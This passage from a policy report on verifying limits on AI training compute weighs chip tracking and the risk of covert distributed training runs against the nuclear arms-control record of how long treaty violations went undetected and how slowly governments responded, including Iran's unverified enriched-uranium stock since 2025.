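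Scher and Thiergart had already argued for tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. If inspectors know where nearly all chips are, the operator has few chips to put in a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that successfully tracking new chips would limit the search to those that existed when the treaty began. The first inventory is therefore especially important, because a chip left out of it may never appear in a later inspection.

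Another reply is that a hidden project would be too small to keep up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario behind this reply assumes a covert project with about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent. Such a project might well fall behind in a race, but at 40 percent utilization it could perform 10^26 operations in six days. Its small share of the world's chips therefore doesn't help an inspector who has to enforce a fixed threshold.

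### Training split across many sites

An operator may not need a large hidden site if it can divide training among many small ones. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume this will work with little loss of efficiency, so their verification plans have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart also warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run.

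If the small sites are declared, inspectors can treat them as one large operator. Shavit considers a government that makes several firms each contribute a few chips, and proposes sampling from all the world's chips. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Detecting the run earlier would require checking more chips.

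Undeclared small sites are harder to deal with. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that an evader could secretly collect thousands of chips in groups below this limit and connect them over the internet. The draft prohibits this, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny any violation.

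MIRI's solution is to also require registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In its simulations, this nearly doubles the evader's costs and forces it to use five times as many sites. The evader would need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians who install and maintain the equipment might report the operation. Challenge inspections could then reveal links between one site and the others. MIRI thinks the operation is highly unlikely to stay secret, but doesn't estimate how long discovery would take.

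An operation spread over more sites gives inspectors more chances to find it. If it has 10,000 sites and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery before the deadline, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 63 percent. But finding one site stops the run only if it exposes the whole operation, and MIRI concedes that an evader can disguise the network traffic between sites. If only one discovery in ten reveals the connection to the other sites, the chance of stopping the run in time falls to about 10 percent. Inspectors who find a small group of chips therefore need to establish quickly what those chips were working on, which again depends on records.

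## How long real violations went undetected, and how long the response took

In the best-known violations of arms control treaties, years passed before outsiders could prove what a state was doing. Delays in the timing models are weeks or months long, partly because the models assume the inspector knows where to look. In most historical cases, inspectors did not know the site existed.

### Five cases

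The table lists five cases. Detection here means the first solid evidence that inspectors or other governments acted on or made public. An effective response is the first step that stopped or reversed at least part of the activity, even temporarily. An asterisk marks a disputed date.

| Case | Start | Detection | How | First effective response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, secret uranium enrichment | 1982* | Mid-1991, after 9 years | Defector and postwar inspections | Destruction of weapons site, spring 1992 (less than 1 year later) |
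| North Korea, plutonium separation | 1989* | 1992, after 3 years | Inspectors' samples, satellite images | Freeze, October 1994 (2 years later) |
| Iran, centrifuge program and Natanz plant | 1985* | August 2002, after 17 years | Exiled opposition group | Temporary suspension, November 2003 (15 months later) |
| Iran, Fordow plant | 2006* | September 2009*, after 3 years | Western intelligence | End of enrichment to 20 percent, January 2014 (over 4 years later) |
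| Soviet Union, biological weapons | 1975 | 1989*, after 14 years | Defector | Russian decree, April 1992* (2.5 years later) |

Some of the disputes are about facts. North Korea maintained that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Iran told the IAEA that it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build Fordow, but the agency's November 2009 report cited satellite images of construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The date of detection in the Soviet case depends on how much evidence counts as detection. American officials suspected a violation after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but they had no inside account until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain.

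Other disputes are legal. Construction at Natanz began only about two years before an opposition group revealed the plant, and building it in secret was not clearly a violation. The IAEA explains that the original rules required design information only 180 days before a plant was due to receive nuclear material. The table therefore counts from 1985, when Iran says its centrifuge program began. By the time of Fordow, the agency held Iran to a stricter rule, which requires a state to declare a plant as soon as it decides to build it, but Iran claimed to have returned to the older rule.

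### Inspected sites and secret sites

Only the North Korean case arose mainly at a declared site. North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, and in May the country declared a single separation of about 90 grams of plutonium. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear center that summer. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium-241, which builds up as one of the plutonium isotopes decays, so the amount of americium indicates when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Inspectors found the discrepancy within a few months of the declaration, although the first separation was three years old by then.

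Regular inspections in other countries missed small violations at declared sites. Iraq separated a few grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research center, while inspectors were visiting the declared reactors there. Iran conducted plutonium separation experiments in Tehran in the 1990s (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026) and disclosed them only in 2003. Both amounts were far below the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as significant.

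Iraq also came close to testing the timing models at a declared site. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded research reactor fuel and make one weapon by April 1991. Inspectors visited about twice a year, and in November 1990 they found the fuel in place. If Iraq had removed it right after that visit, they would not have been due back until about May, a month after the target date. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 ended the plan. Inspectors learned its full extent only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected.

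The other long delays occurred where there were no routine inspections. Iraq developed its enrichment technology in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no right to enter routinely, and built its production plants elsewhere. The treaty the Soviet Union had joined did not provide for inspections. These cases and the two Iranian ones came to light through defectors, exiles, intelligence agencies or defeat in war. Inspectors contributed a great deal once they knew where to go. In 2003, for example, they found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz. Such particle sampling was introduced in 1995. The safeguards specialist Marvin Miller, quoted by Cochran, considers it a significant deterrent at declared enrichment plants because operators can hardly avoid releasing some particles.

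The record contains no confirmed case of a state secretly taking a significant quantity from a stock that inspectors visited regularly. This may be because inspections deter such diversions, or because they push states towards secret sites. The second explanation would also account for why the long delays occurred at secret sites. Either way, a better inspection schedule for declared sites would have done little to help detect Natanz or the Soviet laboratories.

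The timing models leave out this part of the delay, which can be long. The four violations outside regularly inspected facilities went undetected for 11 years on average. If the chance of detection were the same every month, it would be roughly 0.8 percent a month, or 9 percent within the first year. The monthly figure is well below the 5 percent assumed earlier for a hidden data center, though a data center may be easier to notice than a centrifuge hall.

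The discovery in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

### The time between detection and response

None of the responses in the table came within weeks. The fastest came after Iraq had lost a war and a Security Council resolution had given inspectors the power to search the country and destroy what they found. Even then, most of a year passed between the discovery of the enrichment program in mid-1991 and the demolition of Al Atheer, the main weapons research site.

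North Korea was better able to resist. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold waste from undeclared plutonium separation. North Korea refused, and in March it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board referred the case to the Security Council in April. A year later, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how the reactor had been run. The agreement of October 1994 froze the reactor and the separation plant but did not settle how much plutonium the country already had. The freeze lasted until the end of 2002, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006.

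A response can also stop an activity only partly or temporarily. Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003, resumed it in 2006, and accepted lasting limits only in 2015, almost 13 years after Natanz was exposed. Russia's 1992 decree banned work on biological weapons, but foreign experts never gained access to the main military laboratories, so outsiders cannot confirm that all the work ended.

A more recent case shows how slow the formal steps can be. From 2019 on, IAEA inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared sites in Iran, which Western officials suspect come from a weapons program that ended in 2003. The IAEA's board declared Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. On 9 September 2026, 15 months later, it voted to report the case to the Security Council, with 23 of its 35 members in favor and three against, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security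 Council* (2026). Sanctions remain unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

This delay was partly deliberate. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, told the board that it had postponed a mandatory step for more than a year to give Iran more chances to cooperate. A pause for diplomacy may be sensible, but in the timing models it adds to the delay just as a late inspection does.

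### Breakout time and the 2015 agreement with Iran

The 2015 agreement with Iran dealt with slow responses by making a violation take longer. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon if it openly abandoned its limits and used its known plants. It excludes the time needed to shape the metal and build the weapon. The American government estimated Iran's breakout time before the agreement at two to three months, and in the negotiations it sought a breakout time of at least a year, to be maintained for ten years.

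How long enrichment takes depends on how many centrifuges a state has, how good they are and how far it has already enriched its uranium. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Producing one significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units if the waste retains 0.3 percent uranium-235. The agreement allowed Iran to keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent, which already represented about 900 units, so about 4,500 remained. Iran could enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. If each performed 0.9 units a year, their annual total would be about 4,600, and the remaining work would take almost a year.

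The limits on centrifuges and on the uranium stockpile were both necessary. With twice as many centrifuges, the same calculation gives about six months. If Iran had kept to the permitted number of centrifuges but held two tonnes of the same low-enriched material, it would already have had more than enough partly enriched uranium for one weapon, and only a small share of the enrichment work would have remained.

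The agreement also let inspectors visit Natanz daily, and instruments there measured enrichment continuously. A dispute about access to an undeclared place could last at most 24 days. If a party then complained of a serious violation, the agreement allowed 35 days for talks, unless the parties extended them, and 30 more before the earlier UN sanctions returned automatically. These periods add up to 89 days, about a quarter of the breakout time. In the terms of the AI calculation, the negotiators chose T so that a useful amount of time would be left after subtracting R.

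One objection to breakout time is that it describes only known plants. Cochran, again quoting Miller, lists breakout as one of three risks with centrifuge plants, along with secret misuse of a declared plant and construction of a hidden one. A state that fears a military response to an open breakout has good reason to prefer secrecy. The agreement therefore also let inspectors monitor the production of centrifuges and uranium ore, so a secret plant would have needed a secret supply of both. Another objection is that a year helps only if governments use it. Defenders of a one-year breakout time could answer that it at least leaves time for several attempts at diplomacy, while three weeks leaves time for none.

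The one-year breakout time did not last. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in July 2019. Iran started enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, and in July 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks. The European parties triggered the return of UN sanctions only in August 2025, six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. The last legal step then took the 30 days set by the agreement.

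Enriching uranium to 60 percent shortens the breakout time so much because most of the separative work needed to reach 90 percent is already done. About 49 kg of this uranium would yield one significant quantity at 90 percent after roughly 60 more units of separative work, if the waste contained 20 percent uranium-235. One group of 174 advanced centrifuges, each performing five units a year, could do this in less than a month. The location of the 60 percent stock therefore matters more than the number of centrifuges at the large plants.

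### Iran since June 2025

IAEA inspectors have not seen Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent since Israel attacked the country on 13 June 2025. The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of it, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 percent, the whole amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. The United States also struck Iran, and by the end of June the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

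Under the agency's one-month goal, inspectors should have checked the stock by mid-July 2025, and on 30 July the agency told Iran that the verification was overdue. By 5 December 2026, 540 days after the first attack, the verification was almost 17 months late. Those 540 days are more than 25 times the agency's highest estimate of the time needed to turn an enriched uranium compound into weapon components, which is three weeks.

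These figures describe missing verification and do not show that Iran has diverted anything. In February 2026 the agency and Western governments believed that most of the material was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. But the agency has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is, based on visits, seals and cameras. In June 2026 it could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

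For several months inspections seemed likely to resume. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures, and inspectors visited several undamaged facilities that autumn. Iran terminated the agreement on 20 November. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and the agency asked for access. Iran refused, citing the attacks. Inspectors could tell from the images where to look, but not what the vehicles were carrying. New American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February, and inspections stopped again.

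In June 2026, an interim deal between the United States and Iran raised expectations that inspectors would return. According to Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, signaled that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran insisted this would happen only after a final deal. Inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

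By November the two sides were no closer. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran said talks on monitoring could not continue under the threat of further attacks, though it reaffirmed its commitment to safeguards once conditions permit. The agency replied that it could return at short notice. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that on 19 November the four Western powers accused Iran of stonewalling and said that no technical reason prevented access.

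On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the attacks began that day and they have never seen it. Diplomats believe that it is in the tunnel complex, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The plant therefore fits neither the declared nor the undeclared category, though a timing model would count it as a known facility.

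The Iranian case also differs from the models because the operator can refuse inspection. A refusal has no detection delay, but inspectors still don't know whether it conceals a diversion. A treaty can treat refusal as a violation, and the IAEA regards access as a legal obligation, but governments may hesitate to respond as strongly as they would to missing uranium. Iran cites the military threat as its reason, which even governments that want inspections to resume find somewhat persuasive. The IAEA calls the situation unprecedented.

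When inspectors return, they will have to conduct the full verification that comes at the end of the reference period in the models, but it may be less conclusive than in the models. If some uranium is missing, inspectors will have to work out whether Iran removed it or the bombing dispersed or buried it. They may also be unable to tell when it disappeared, which would leave the detection delay unknown.

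### Limits of the record

Five cases are too few to estimate a typical delay, and the average depends heavily on uncertain dates. The four cases outside regularly inspected sites average 11 years. The average is only about four years if the delay for Natanz starts with its construction, the delay for Fordow starts on Iran's own date, and the delay for Sverdlovsk ends with the first American suspicions. Using the earliest construction date for Fordow and leaving the other dates unchanged raises the average from 11 years to almost 12.

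Investigators reconstructed most of the start dates years later from documents, interviews and samples, often with help from the state that had hidden the program. Such a state may prefer a late date to make the violation look shorter, or an early date to attribute it to a previous government.

Detection dates are also uncertain, because intelligence agencies seldom reveal when they first learned of a site. American officials said in 2009 that they had known about Fordow for some time before its exposure, so the site was detected earlier than the table shows, and the response took longer.

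Violations that were never found can't be counted, and leaving them out makes the average delay look too short, perhaps by a wide margin. Small violations that inspectors found and corrected quickly are also more likely to be missing, because they attract less attention than famous cases, and their absence makes the average look too long. Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, hid a plutonium separation plant beneath its Dimona reactor for years, as Cochran notes. That case is outside the table because Israel broke no treaty, but it shows how long a state can conceal a plant even when foreign governments know about the reactor above it.
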